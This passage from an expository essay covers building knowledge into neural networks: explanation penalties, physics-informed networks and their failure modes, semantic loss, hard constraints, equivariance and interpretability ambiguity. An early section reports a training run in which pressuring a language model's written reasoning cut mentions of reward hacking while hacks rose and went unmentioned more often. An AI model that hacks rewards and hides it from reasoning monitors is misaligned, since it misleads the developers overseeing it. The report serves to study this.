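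Such knowledge can also reduce the amount of training data a network needs. On small artificial pictures, a network penalised for relying on irrelevant pixels reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, instead of almost 10,000. An expert who doesn't know in advance which inputs are misleading can use another of Ross's methods, which trains a series of networks and penalises each for relying on the same inputs as the earlier ones. The expert then chooses the network with the most sensible explanation.

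A pixel often means little by itself, so experts may find it easier to judge combinations of inputs. *Useful interpretability for real-world machine learning* (Singh, 2022) presents a later method that penalises the importance of such combinations.

### When the explanation changes but the behaviour does not

Penalising an explanation helps only if the network's behaviour changes along with it. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes to an input, and the squares in Ross's training pictures came in only ten shades of grey, 25 apart. A network's output could be flat around each of these shades and jump somewhere in between. The gradient for the square, and therefore the penalty, would then be zero in every training picture, even though the network still used the square to identify the digit. Ross's network evidently did not learn to do this, because the random shades in the test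 pictures would have exposed it, but a low penalty alone could not have ruled it out.

The risk is greater when the explanation is text the model writes. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

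If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. The model would still have mentioned most of its hacks, but a developer who counted only the hacking terms would have thought the problem was shrinking.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline.

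Ross's penalty is less exposed to this problem because the gradient is computed from the same function that produces the answer. A language model's reasoning and its final solution are separate pieces of text, so training can change one without fixing the other. In both cases, developers can check the behaviour directly by making the shortcut useless, as Ross did with the random shades, and seeing whether the model still succeeds.

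## Equations and logical rules in the training loss

Experts can also write what they know as a penalty on the network's outputs. To teach a network that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, the computer runs it twice for each patient, once with asthma and once without, and adds this to the loss:

max(0, risk without asthma − risk with asthma)²

If the predicted risks are 11% without asthma and 8% with it, the penalty is 0.03² = 0.0009. If asthma raises the predicted risk, the penalty is zero.

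A penalty of this kind is a soft constraint. The total loss is then

loss = error on the training examples + λ · violation of the knowledge

The main argument for soft constraints is their flexibility. Gradient descent can work on any statement whose violation changes gradually with the weights, so an expert can add an equation, an inequality or a logical rule without redesigning the network. The violation often depends only on the network's outputs, so training can also use unlabelled examples.

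However, a penalty with weight λ only discourages the network from breaking the rule. Suppose that patients with asthma die 3 percentage points less often in the data than similar patients without it, and let d be the network's predicted risk of death with asthma minus its predicted risk without it. A simplified loss for negative d is (d + 0.03)² + λd², which is lowest at d = −0.03/(1 + λ). With λ = 9, the network still predicts that asthma lowers the risk of death, by 0.3 points instead of 3. A larger λ shrinks this error further, but no finite value removes it, and a very large one can make training unstable or slow. Hard constraints avoid this trade-off by making violations impossible.

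### Physics-informed neural networks

The best-known soft constraints are the equations of physics. In 2019, Maziar Raissi, Paris Perdikaris and George Karniadakis described physics-informed neural networks, or PINNs, which represent the solution of a differential equation. The network takes a position x and a time t and outputs a quantity u(x, t), such as the temperature there. A computer can calculate the exact derivatives of this output with respect to x and t, using the same technique that finds the gradients for training. It then puts these derivatives into the equation and calculates the difference between the two sides, called the residual.

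Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, write the loss as a sum of three averages:

loss = λ_F · mean of F(u)² + λ_B · mean of B(u)² + λ_I · mean of I(u)²

F(u) is the residual at a set of check points inside the region, B(u) is the mismatch with the known conditions at the region's edges, and I(u) is the mismatch with the known starting state. The original method set all three weights to 1. Someone who also has measurements can add the squared error on them as a fourth term.

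The equation u′ = −u with u(0) = 1 shows why these weights matter. It describes something that decays at a rate proportional to how much is left, and its solution is e^(−t), which falls to about 0.37 at t = 1. With N check points, the loss is

loss = (1/N) Σ (u′(tₖ) + u(tₖ))² + λ (u(0) − 1)²

Every function c · e^(−t) satisfies the equation, including u = 0, whose slope and value are zero everywhere. Only the second term of the loss, λ(c − 1)², differs between these functions. If λ is 0.001, the zero function has a loss of just 0.001, so someone who looked at the total alone might think training had succeeded.

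The weight also affects the course of training. Suppose the network can produce only a constant c early in training. The loss is then c² + λ(c − 1)², which is lowest at c = λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.01, the best constant is about 0.01, so training moves towards the zero function. With λ = 100, it is about 0.99, which nearly fits the starting value but not the equation. Researchers therefore often adjust the weights during training.

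Engineers usually solve such equations by dividing the region into a mesh of small cells. A PINN needs no mesh, and it can estimate an unknown physical constant from measurements while solving the equation. However, *The Ill-Posed Foundations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Their Finite-Difference Variants* (Langer, 2026) cites recent studies in which PINNs did not beat a standard mesh method in accuracy or efficiency on common benchmarks.

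### Gaps between the check points

Even with well-chosen weights, the computer checks the equation at only a limited number of points. Suppose the first check point in the decay example is at t = 0.01. A function could start at 1, drop to 0 before t = 0.01 and stay there. This function is wrong almost everywhere, but its loss is zero for any λ because it has the right starting value and a residual of zero at every check point.

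Langer proves that this problem is general. If the loss of a sufficiently wide PINN has one minimiser, it has infinitely many. The proof constructs a function Φ that is nonzero somewhere, but whose value and derivatives used in the equation are all zero at every check point. Adding any multiple of Φ, however large, to the network's output leaves the loss unchanged. A network with the lowest possible loss can therefore be arbitrarily far from the true solution, even when the equation has only one solution.

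A very small network can already have this problem. Langer's example is the equation u′ = a with a known starting value. Take a = 1, u(0) = 0 and a first check point at t = 0.2, and consider this network with two hidden units:

u(t) = ReLU(t/2) + ReLU(t/2 − 0.05)

Its slope is ½ up to t = 0.1 and 1 from then on. At every check point, the slope is correct but the output is 0.05 too low. The loss is the same for any other shortfall from 0 up to 0.1.

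The theorem proves that wrong minimisers exist, but not that training finds them. Langer also leaves open whether a penalty on large weights would make the minimiser unique.

One way to close some of the gaps is to replace the derivatives with differences between neighbouring points on a grid. With a spacing of 0.1, the decay equation becomes

(u(t + 0.1) − u(t)) / 0.1 = −u(t)

Starting from 1, the network must now output 0.9 at t = 0.1 and 0.81 at t = 0.2. It can't drop to zero, because each value depends on the one before. Langer proves that if the grid equations have a single solution, every network with zero loss agrees with it at the grid points. The network can still take any value between those points. It is in effect another way to run a traditional numerical method, and it has the same error as the grid equations (the true value at t = 0.2 is about 0.819).

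### Overfitting to the check points

Andersen and Matsubara found that trained networks do end up with solutions that fit only the check points. One of their tests was the convection equation, in which a wave travels without changing shape:

∂u/∂t + 50 · ∂u/∂x = 0

The wave starts as sin x, so the solution is sin(x − 50t). PINNs learn this easily when the wave is slow, but at a speed of 50 the network's output was zero over most of the region. Other researchers had attributed such failures to rounding errors or to an optimiser stuck at a poor solution. Andersen and Matsubara plotted the residual and found that it was large between the check points but dropped sharply at them. The training loss fell while the loss on a much larger set of random points stayed high, so the network had overfitted to the check points.

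More precise arithmetic did not prevent this. Earlier researchers had solved the wave equation with 64-bit numbers and 10,201 check points inside the region, but the network failed with the same precision and only 144 points.

The remedy also penalises how fast the residual changes near each check point. For the decay equation, the residual is r(t) = u′(t) + u(t), and the extra penalty is proportional to r′(tₖ)². If the residual is large on both sides of a check point and passes through zero only there, r′ is large and so is the penalty. Andersen and Matsubara combined this with 64-bit numbers and compared the result with three leading methods:

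| Equation | Best earlier method: average relative error, check points | With the new penalty: average relative error, check points |
|---|---|---|
| Convection | 0.59%, 10,403 | 0.0005%, 800 |
| Reaction | 0.92%, 10,403 | 0.0011%, 456 |
| Wave | 0.80%, 10,504 | 0.038%, 444 |
| Allen–Cahn | 1.6%, 10,504 | 0.0096%, 4,396 |

The extra derivatives can double the computation in each training step, but the network needed fewer steps and far fewer points. An ordinary penalty on large weights also fixed the convection failure, though it took longer and left a larger error.

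The paper's own results for the Allen–Cahn equation show that its title is broader than its evidence. The training loss and the loss on other points both stayed high, so the network was not overfitting. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers solved the problem, which Andersen and Matsubara agree was a difficulty with optimisation.

Langer's argument still applies to the remedy, because the same proof works if one more derivative of Φ is zero at each check point. The function that drops to zero before the first check point would also avoid the new penalty, since its residual is flat at every point the computer checks. The remedy probably works because it makes training less likely to reach such functions. The small errors in the table support this, but only for four equations whose solutions the researchers could compare with the network's output.

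### Wrong solutions without fixed check points

An obvious precaution is to draw new check points at every training step, so that there is nothing to memorise. Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues (2026) did this in *Low Residuals, Wrong Value*, and their networks still learned wrong solutions.

In one example, a pursuer chases an evader around a circle of length 2. The pursuer moves at speed 1.2, the evader moves at speed 1, and the pursuer catches the evader when they are 0.08 apart. The network has to learn how long the evader can survive, up to a time limit, if both play perfectly. The gap closes at speed 0.2, so an evader 0.48 away survives for (0.48 − 0.08)/0.2 = 2 units of time.

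The difficulty is that the equation for this survival time constrains the size of the slope but not its sign. A simpler equation has the same problem:

|u′| = 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, with u = 0 at both ends

The intended solution is the distance to the nearer end, which rises to ½ in the middle and falls again. But a zigzag with ten teeth, each 0.05 high, also has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at its corners, and random points almost never land exactly on a corner.

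A neural network with smooth units has to round the corners slightly, and check points in the rounded parts add to the loss. Training can lower this loss by sharpening the corners. Removing a tooth would raise the loss, because the slope would have to be wrong over a whole region for a while. So once the teeth have formed, gradient descent tends to sharpen them. In the chase, each false valley acts like an extra place where the pursuer can catch the evader, so these solutions never overestimate the survival time.

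Jimenez and colleagues compared four networks on the circle and on two- and four-dimensional versions of it, in which a path that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite side. They trained each network ten times on each space.

| What the network received | Runs that found the right solution |
|---|---|
| Smooth repeating functions of the evader's position | 0 of 30 |
| The position, with a penalty if opposite sides had different values | 20 of 30 |
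| The possible routes between the players, with the smallest resulting output as the answer | 27 of 30 |
| The shortest route and its length | 30 of 30 |

The worst failures could not be detected from the loss. In four dimensions, the network with repeating functions typically reached a loss of 0.000043, but only 16% of its survival times were within 5% of the truth. In two dimensions, the network with the penalty had a slightly higher loss, 0.000048, yet nearly all its survival times were within 5% of the truth.

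That second network failed only in four dimensions, and for a different reason. The slope close to the pursuer determines the values farther away. On the circle, about 84 of the 2,048 random points in each step fell in the narrow band next to the pursuer, but in four dimensions an average of only 0.1 did. The network therefore had almost no information about the slope there.

The network that received the shortest distance succeeded every time, but that distance was a big hint, because the true survival time depends on the players' positions only through it. For most equations, nobody knows such a quantity in advance.

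Jimenez and colleagues also provide a test that works without the true solution. The correct function can have sharp peaks but no sharp valleys. For a small step h, the test therefore checks whether

V(y + h) + V(y − h) − 2V(y) ≤ C · h²

where C is a limit on how strongly V may curve upwards. At the bottom of a valley with slopes of −5 and 5, a step of 0.01 makes the left side 0.1. The right side is only 0.0001 · C, so the valley fails unless C is at least 1,000. At a peak with the same slopes, the left side is −0.1 and the test passes. The test caught the zigzag solutions and the three harmful failures of the network that chose between routes. It relies on a mathematical property, convexity, that many other games lack.

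All three studies imply that a low training loss does not show that a network has solved its equation, but they differ on what would. Langer's proof and the overfitting that Andersen and Matsubara found both concern fixed check points. Testing the residual at new points can detect that kind of failure, but not a zigzag, which satisfies the equation at almost every new point too. Penalising changes in the residual might discourage sharp zigzags, but it could also penalise a correct solution with a sharp ridge, and Jimenez and colleagues did not try it. Before trusting a small residual, a user therefore needs to know whether the equation and boundary conditions allow only one solution of the kind that the network can approximate.

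### The search for a fluid singularity

These weaknesses matter less if a PINN is used only to find a candidate answer that someone can check by other means. In September 2026, a team from Caltech and Berkeley used one this way to study the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. They looked for evidence that a smooth flow in unlimited space can blow up, meaning that some quantity in it becomes infinite after a finite time (Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar, 2026, *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³*).

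They searched for a flow pattern that keeps its shape while it shrinks and spins faster. If the blow-up happens at time T, the pattern's size is proportional to (T − t)^½ and its rotation rate is proportional to 1/(T − t). Whenever the time left falls to a quarter of what it was, the pattern halves in size and spins four times as fast. In coordinates that shrink with it, the pattern stands still, so the network only has to represent one fixed shape.

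A fluid at rest also satisfies these equations, just as u = 0 satisfies the decay equation. Ganeshram and colleagues say that other PINNs had converged to such trivial solutions, and that preventing this required a suitable mix of soft and hard constraints. For example, a constraint that fixes the size of the flow at one point rules out a fluid at rest.

But some constraints made training harder. Researchers often keep the singularity in one place and require mirror symmetry along the axis of rotation. Training consistently failed with that symmetry imposed. Ganeshram and colleagues instead let the singularity travel along the axis and found its speed through training. The travelling and stationary descriptions are mathematically equivalent for the Euler equations, but the travelling one gave the optimiser more freedom. So whether a network learns a piece of knowledge can depend on its mathematical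 formulation.

The solution also had to be very accurate. The popular optimiser Adam reduced the mean squared residual to about 10⁻⁴, and two more advanced optimisers reduced it to 10⁻⁶ and then 10⁻¹⁰. The team also added networks to correct the remaining errors and placed more check points where the residual was largest. When they let training choose the exponent in the formula for the size, it settled close to ½, the value earlier theory had identified as most promising. This agreement is encouraging because it was not built in.

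They then replaced the network with splines, which are polynomials joined piece by piece. A computer can differentiate a spline exactly and calculate with ranges that are certain to contain the true numbers. This gives a proved limit on the residual everywhere, including between the check points. For one of the equations, the largest residual they found in the network at 100 million random points was 0.0036, and the largest residual of the spline anywhere was 0.0037.

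A small residual doesn't prove that an exact solution lies nearby. To prove that, the team has to show that the pattern is stable, meaning that a real flow that starts close to it stays close until the blow-up. A companion paper, *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (2026), sets out a plan for the proof, which requires a long but finite list of calculations. On September 8, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called the pattern a promising candidate, but noted that its stability had not been rigorously proved and that doing so might take enormous effort.

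Others have since proved that such blow-ups happen. On November 20, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had proved blow-up for the Euler equations, with heavy use of AI. Alpöge and Buckmaster also proved it for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Both proofs apply to fluids with no outside force acting on them, and both have a version in the proof checker Lean. Mathematicians at OpenAI had already shown in September that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

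Alpöge and Buckmaster's Navier–Stokes proof works similarly. They build an approximate solution numerically, then prove that an exact one exists close to it. These results settle whether the flows can blow up, but not whether the pattern that Ganeshram and colleagues found is stable.

### Semantic loss for logical rules

A logical rule is either true or false, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, solves this by using the probability that the network's answers obey the rule:

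semantic loss = −ln P(the rule holds)

The computer finds P by adding up the probabilities of all combinations of answers that satisfy the rule, treating the answers as independent. Suppose a picture shows exactly one of three animals, and a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, "dog" 0.3 and "horse" 0.2.

| Combination | Probability |
|---|---|
| Cat only | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 |
| Dog only | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096 |
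| Horse only | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056 |
| Exactly one | 0.488 |

The rule holds with probability 0.488, so the loss is −ln 0.488 = 0.717. Raising the probability of "cat" by 0.01 would raise P by 0.0018, while raising "dog" or "horse" by the same amount would lower it by 0.0024 or 0.0026. Gradient descent therefore makes "cat" more likely and the other two less likely. This requires no label, so the rule can help a network learn from unlabelled pictures.

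But if the picture shows a dog, the rule makes the network more confident in the wrong answer. A network that classified every picture as a cat would have a semantic loss of zero, just as u = 0 has a residual of zero. More complicated rules can also be satisfied when the network has learned the wrong meanings for the concepts in them. The labelled examples have to rule out such solutions, as the boundary term does for a PINN.

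The balance again depends on a weight. If the picture has the label "dog", the usual loss is −ln 0.3, which pushes the probability of "dog" up with a strength of 1/0.3, or about 3.33. The semantic loss pushes it down with a strength of 0.24/0.488, or about 0.49. If the weight on the rule is more than about 6.8, training makes the correct answer less likely.

The semantic loss has the advantage of depending only on what a rule means. A cruder method replaces "and" with multiplication, so if "cat" scores 0.6, "cat and cat" scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, even though the two statements mean the same thing. The semantic loss is the same for both because the same combinations of answers satisfy them.

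This can make the loss term slow to compute. Twenty yes-or-no answers have more than a million combinations. Only 20 of them satisfy the rule "exactly one answer is yes", but other rules can allow far more. Programs can often rewrite a rule so that many combinations share the same calculations, but for some rules even the rewritten version is too large.

Treating the answers as independent also penalises justified uncertainty. If the picture is too blurred to tell the three animals apart, the network should give each a probability of ⅓. The rule then holds with a probability of only 3 × ⅓ × ⅔ × ⅔ = 0.444, and the loss is 0.81. Three independent probabilities can't express certainty that exactly one animal is present without also specifying which one, so the loss falls only if the network gives a more definite answer.

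A lower semantic loss doesn't always mean that the final answers obey the rule. Suppose the network answers "yes" for every animal whose probability is above 0.5. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, it answers "yes" only for "cat" and obeys the rule. With 0.49, 0.02 and 0.02, its loss is slightly lower, at 0.712, but it answers "no" for all three and breaks the rule. Anyone who needs the rule to hold therefore has to check the final answers as well as the loss.

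## Knowledge built into the architecture

A hard constraint makes that check unnecessary, because no setting of the weights can break the rule. For the asthma rule, an engineer could have the network compute two numbers, a and b, from everything else in the patient's record, and then calculate

risk score = a + b² · s

where s is 1 if the patient has asthma and 0 otherwise. Since b² is never negative, asthma can't lower the predicted risk, whatever the data show. The network doesn't have to learn the rule from examples, and there is no penalty weight to choose.

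The same approach works for the starting value of the decay equation. The engineer defines the solution as u(t) = 1 + t · N(t), where N is the network, instead of penalising a wrong start. At t = 0 the second term vanishes, so u(0) = 1 for any N. This rules out the zero function, which was a possible result when the penalty weight was small.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping-based Hard-constrained Physics-Informed Neural Networks for unbounded wave problems*, did this for sound spreading from a cylinder into unlimited space. They wrote the pressure at the cylinder and the fading of the waves with distance into the formula, leaving only the wave equation in the loss. Across ten wavelengths, the error stayed below 0.075%, while an ordinary PINN's error reached 90% for the shortest waves. Training took 52 to 79 seconds, while the ordinary PINN took more than 450 at its slowest.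 But far from the cylinder, the exact solution has almost the form they wrote in, so the network had little left to learn. They also compressed the unlimited space into a finite region, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the hard constraints.

### Equivariance

Symmetries are the best-known knowledge that engineers build into networks. Rotating a molecule, for example, should rotate the predicted forces on its atoms by the same angle. Let g be a transformation from some group, meaning a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. Let φ(g) be its effect on the input and ψ(g) its effect on the output. A network f is equivariant if, for every x and every g in the group,

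f(φ(g)x) = ψ(g)f(x)

In words, transforming the input and then predicting gives the same result as predicting and then transforming the output. If transforming the input should leave the output unchanged, as when someone rotates a microscope slide, ψ(g) does nothing and the property is called invariance.

Convolution makes a layer equivariant to shifts by using the same weights at every position. Suppose four pixels form a ring, and each output is twice its own pixel plus the next one:

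yᵢ = 2xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁

The input (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (2, 0, 0, 1). Shifting the input one place to the right gives (0, 1, 0, 0), and the output becomes (1, 2, 0, 0), which is the first output shifted by one place. An unrestricted layer between four pixels and four outputs has 16 weights to learn, but equivariance to shifts leaves only four. (Ordinary photographs have edges, where the symmetry is only approximate.)

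Another method, group averaging, works for a network of any design, even after training. Zhou, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics*, run the network on every transformed version of the input, undo the transformation on each output and take the average:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ ψ(g)⁻¹ f(φ(g)x)

Here |G| is the number of transformations in the group. Suppose the right function must satisfy f(−x) = −f(x), but training has produced f(x) = x³ + x². The group has two members, one that leaves x alone and one that flips its sign, so

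f̄(x) = ½[f(x) − f(−x)] = ½[(x³ + x²) − (−x³ + x²)] = x³

At x = 2 the original function gives 12, and at x = −2 it gives −4. The averaged function gives 8 and −8, as the symmetry requires. Averaging keeps the part of a function that obeys the symmetry and removes the rest.

Averaging also can't raise the expected squared error if the right answers obey the symmetry and transformed inputs are as likely as the originals. For example, if the right function is x³, the x² term that averaging removed was entirely error.

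Zhou and colleagues tried this averaging on trained networks that predict how physical simulations develop. In one simulation, rod-like particles move through a fluid on a square grid, which has eight rotations and reflections. Averaging over all eight lowered the error ten steps ahead from 0.94 to 0.59, where an error of 1 is about as bad as always predicting the mean. Averaging did not help with a shear flow, because the starting conditions broke the symmetry of the equations.

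Averaging over a symmetry group requires several runs of the network for each prediction. Ten interchangeable particles can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, and *Lie Algebra Canonicalization* (2024) warns that summing over a whole group can require a prohibitive amount of computation. For continuous symmetries, Zhou and colleagues averaged over random samples, which gives only approximate equivariance. In a simulation of mixing gas layers, a single random shift raised the one-step error from 0.142 to 0.171. With eight shifts, the one-step error was 0.144, and the ten-step error fell from 0.579 to 0.487.

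*Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (2021) reduces the computation by averaging over a few transformations that depend on the input, while keeping exact equivariance. For instance, if adding the same constant to every input shouldn't change the output, subtracting the inputs' mean and running the network once is enough.

Some groups have no uniform average. For example, a change of units can multiply every length by any positive number, and no probability distribution gives all these numbers equal weight. Zhou and colleagues tested several substitutes for averaging and concluded that they don't consistently outperform training a symmetric model from the start.

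### Projection onto a constraint

An engineer can enforce an equation by adding a final layer that moves the network's predictions to the nearest values that satisfy it. Suppose a network predicts the flow through three pipes that together drain 10 litres a minute from a tank. If it predicts 3, 4 and 5, the total is 2 too high. The final layer subtracts 2/3 from each prediction to get the nearest values that total 10, which are about 2.33, 3.33 and 4.33.

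In *PL-KKT-hPINN*, Mohammadi, Budman and Pulsipher (2026) use the general formula for linear constraints. If the outputs y must satisfy By = b and the network predicts ŷ, the corrected prediction is

ỹ = ŷ − Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹(Bŷ − b)

In the example B is (1, 1, 1), BBᵀ is 3 and Bŷ − b is 2.

If the true values obey the constraint, projection can't increase the total squared error, but it can make a correct prediction wrong. Suppose the true flows are 2, 3 and 5. Projection reduces the squared error from 2 to 2/3, but it makes the third prediction, which was exactly right, too low.

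During training, the computer calculates the loss after the projection, so gradient descent takes the correction into account. Raising the first raw prediction by 0.3 raises the first corrected one by 0.2 and lowers the other two by 0.1 each. Because the projection fixes the total, gradient descent only improves how the network divides it. With linear constraints, the layer requires little more computation than multiplying by a fixed matrix.

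Inequalities take more computation to enforce than equations. With raw predictions of 0.2, 0.3 and 11.5, subtracting 2/3 from each would make two flows negative, so the layer must also keep every flow at or above zero. *Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) handles many such constraints by correcting the prediction repeatedly each time the network runs. The equations hold exactly after any number of corrections, but the other constraints hold exactly only in the limit.

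Tracing the gradient back through every repetition would take a lot of memory. Grontas and colleagues instead compute the gradient from the fact that one more repetition would leave the final result unchanged. For example, if each repetition replaces s with (s + y)/2, the process settles where s = y. Raising y by 1 therefore raises the result by 1, which we can work out without retracing the steps. The implicit function theorem extends this reasoning to many variables.

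Curved constraints generally can't be solved with an exact formula. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) solves them numerically with a version of Newton's method. Mohammadi and colleagues avoid the repeated steps by replacing the curve with straight pieces, but then the guarantee covers only the pieces. If one straight line replaces y = x² between 0 and 1, the layer outputs 0.5 at x = 0.5, where the constraint requires 0.25. Two pieces reduce the largest error from 0.25 to about 0.06.

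### Constraints imposed only during training

In *Projected Stochastic Momentum Methods for Nonlinear Equality-Constrained Optimization for Machine Learning*, Wang, Piermarini and colleagues (2026) impose hard constraints only during training, so that the finished network does no extra work at each prediction. One part of each training step moves the weights towards satisfying the constraints, and the other lowers the loss in directions that, to a first approximation, leave the constraints unaffected.

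They required the equation to hold at only a few points: three for a vibrating spring, ten for a chemical reaction, ten for Burgers' equation (which describes certain waves) and 50 for flow through a porous material. Their method did about as well as a penalty on Burgers' equation and better on the other three problems. The spring comparison may have been uneven. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the penalty method checked the equation only before t = 0.4, but two of the three hard constraints came after that, so their method used information that the penalty method lacked.

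These constraints are "hard" in a much weaker sense than those of a projection layer. The network can still violate the equation between the chosen points, just as a PINN can between its check points.

### Three models of a generator

*Knowledge Integration in Differentiable Models* compares hard constraints with soft ones and with learning from data alone. The test system is a simulated generator connected to a large power grid:

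M · δ″ + D · δ′ + K · sin δ = P

Here δ is the angle of the rotor, M its inertia, D the damping, K the strength of the rotor's coupling to the grid and P the mechanical power. The data-driven model learns how the angle and speed change from one moment to the next. The soft-constrained model is a PINN. The hard-constrained model puts the equation into a numerical solver and learns only M and D.

No task included all three models. In forecasting, the data-driven model and the PINN trained on the first 10 seconds and predicted 20. When the rotor oscillated strongly, the data-driven model's average error in the angle was 4.3% and the PINN's was 27%. This is weak evidence against using the equation, because the PINN trained without measurements and its check points covered only the first 10 seconds. Someone who knows the equation could have placed check points over all 20.

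The second task was to estimate M and D from measurements of the oscillating rotor:

| Noise in the measurements | Hard-constrained: error in M, error in D | PINN: error in M, error in D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0016%, 0.9% | 0.17%, 1.3% |
| 1% | 0.07%, 4.9% | 0.24%, 1.3% |
| 5% | 0.16%, 23% | 0.33%, 2.4% |

The hard-constrained model always estimated the inertia better than the PINN did, but with 5% noise its error in the damping was about ten times as large. Damping has little effect on the motion, so noise easily hides that effect. The researchers conjecture that the PINN can fit some of the noise by bending its predicted curve. The hard-constrained model has only two numbers to adjust, so the noise has to affect those.

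The poor damping estimate had little effect on the third task, steadying the generator after a disturbance. A controller based on the noisy estimates kept the angle within 0.3% of the path it would have followed with the true values. The data-driven model also led to a good controller, with settings within 0.36% of the ideal ones, but under different operating conditions, so the two results don't show which approach is better.

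### When the knowledge is wrong

The generator data came from the same equation that the hard-constrained model contained, so the comparison can't show what happens when the equation is wrong. In the tank example, suppose a leak lets only 9 litres a minute reach the pipes. The projection layer will still make the predictions add up to 10, and no amount of data can correct this. With a penalty, the data could at least move the total towards 9.

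It can also be hard to tell whether a piece of knowledge is correct. The asthma rule holds for patients who get the same care, but the hospital data contradict it, so a network that can't predict a lower risk for asthma patients will fit those data badly. A doctor deciding whom to treat first would want such a network, but a hospital forecasting deaths under its current practice would not.

Much expert knowledge is also too imprecise to build in. A radiologist may know that a lump with smooth edges is usually harmless, but this rule has exceptions, so it can't be written as an equation to project onto. Even an exact symmetry can be wrong for the task, since a network invariant to all rotations can't tell a 6 from a 9.

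One reply is to let training decide how strictly to apply a symmetry. Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, add unrestricted terms to each equivariant layer, in the simplest case

output = β · W_eq x + α · W x

where W_eq is an equivariant weight matrix and W an unrestricted one. During training, α can stay away from zero only as far as the layer's data depart from the symmetry. If the data are fully symmetric, α goes to zero.

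They tested this on sorting three-dimensional shapes into categories. A strictly equivariant network classified 68% correctly, whether the shapes had a standard orientation or random ones. The relaxed network reached 90% on shapes in the standard orientation, where orientation is a useful clue that the strict network cannot use. Most of this gain came from relaxing the symmetry, since an earlier method that did so without the new rule for α reached 89%.

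The relaxed network also reached 80% on the randomly rotated shapes, where the symmetry is exact. This suggests that strict equivariance can make training harder even when it is correct. The unrestricted terms shrank almost to zero in this case, and the researchers then removed them. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) also relaxes the symmetry during training and restores it afterwards, and performs at least as well as strict networks.

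When the data aren't symmetric, however, some of the unrestricted terms remain and the guarantee no longer holds. The same trade-off arises when engineers know only part of an equation and add a neural network to supply the rest. The more freely the network can correct the equation, the weaker the equation's guarantees become.

A guarantee about a network's outputs doesn't explain how the network reaches them. Averaging and projection treat the network as a black box, so their guarantees hold even for a randomised network. That network's three predicted flows would still add up to 10, although it had learned nothing about pipes. Equivariant layers reveal somewhat more, because their activations must shift or rotate along with the input, but someone still has to find out whether a unit detects an ear or a shadow. The hard-constrained generator model avoids the problem because it contains only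 a known equation and two physical quantities, but engineers can build such a model only when they already know almost everything about the system.

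## Does a network have one correct explanation, and does it need one?

If engineers can't build a network from parts they already understand, they have to explain it after training, and more than one explanation may fit. Suppose a network receives an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the network outputs the larger of the two, which always equals X. Setting either unit to 0 while leaving the other alone doesn't change the output, so the circuits A alone and B alone reproduce the behaviour equally well. Running the network on more inputs can't favour one circuit over the other.

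*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this network to show that asking for the smallest circuit doesn't decide between the circuits. Each contains one unit, and swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. Any rule that picks A must therefore rely on something outside the network.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a network has one correct explanation. Realists hold that a trained network carries out one particular algorithm, and that interpretation should find it. Pragmatists judge an explanation by what it helps people predict or change.

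### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for consistent ways to read a circuit's units as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", and found about 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

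They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and using interchange interventions to look for units that could hold each intermediate result. Both algorithms passed every test, and the two fit the network in a total of 159 different ways.

When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of units, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

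These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. Some describe a unit as "P or Q" and others as just "P", where P means that the inputs aren't both 1 and Q means that neither is 1. P is true whenever Q is, so the two descriptions always give the same result.

Other interpretations differ because the method treats every unit as a yes-or-no gate. That same unit's activation has three levels, depending on whether neither, one or both inputs are 1. If the cut-off between "off" and "on" is 0.777, the unit stands for "not both", and if it is 0.987, the unit stands for "exactly one". Reporting all three levels would remove the need to choose between these interpretations.

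But some of the ambiguity is real. In the same network, either of two units could supply the intermediate result "at least one input is 1", just as A and B can both supply X.

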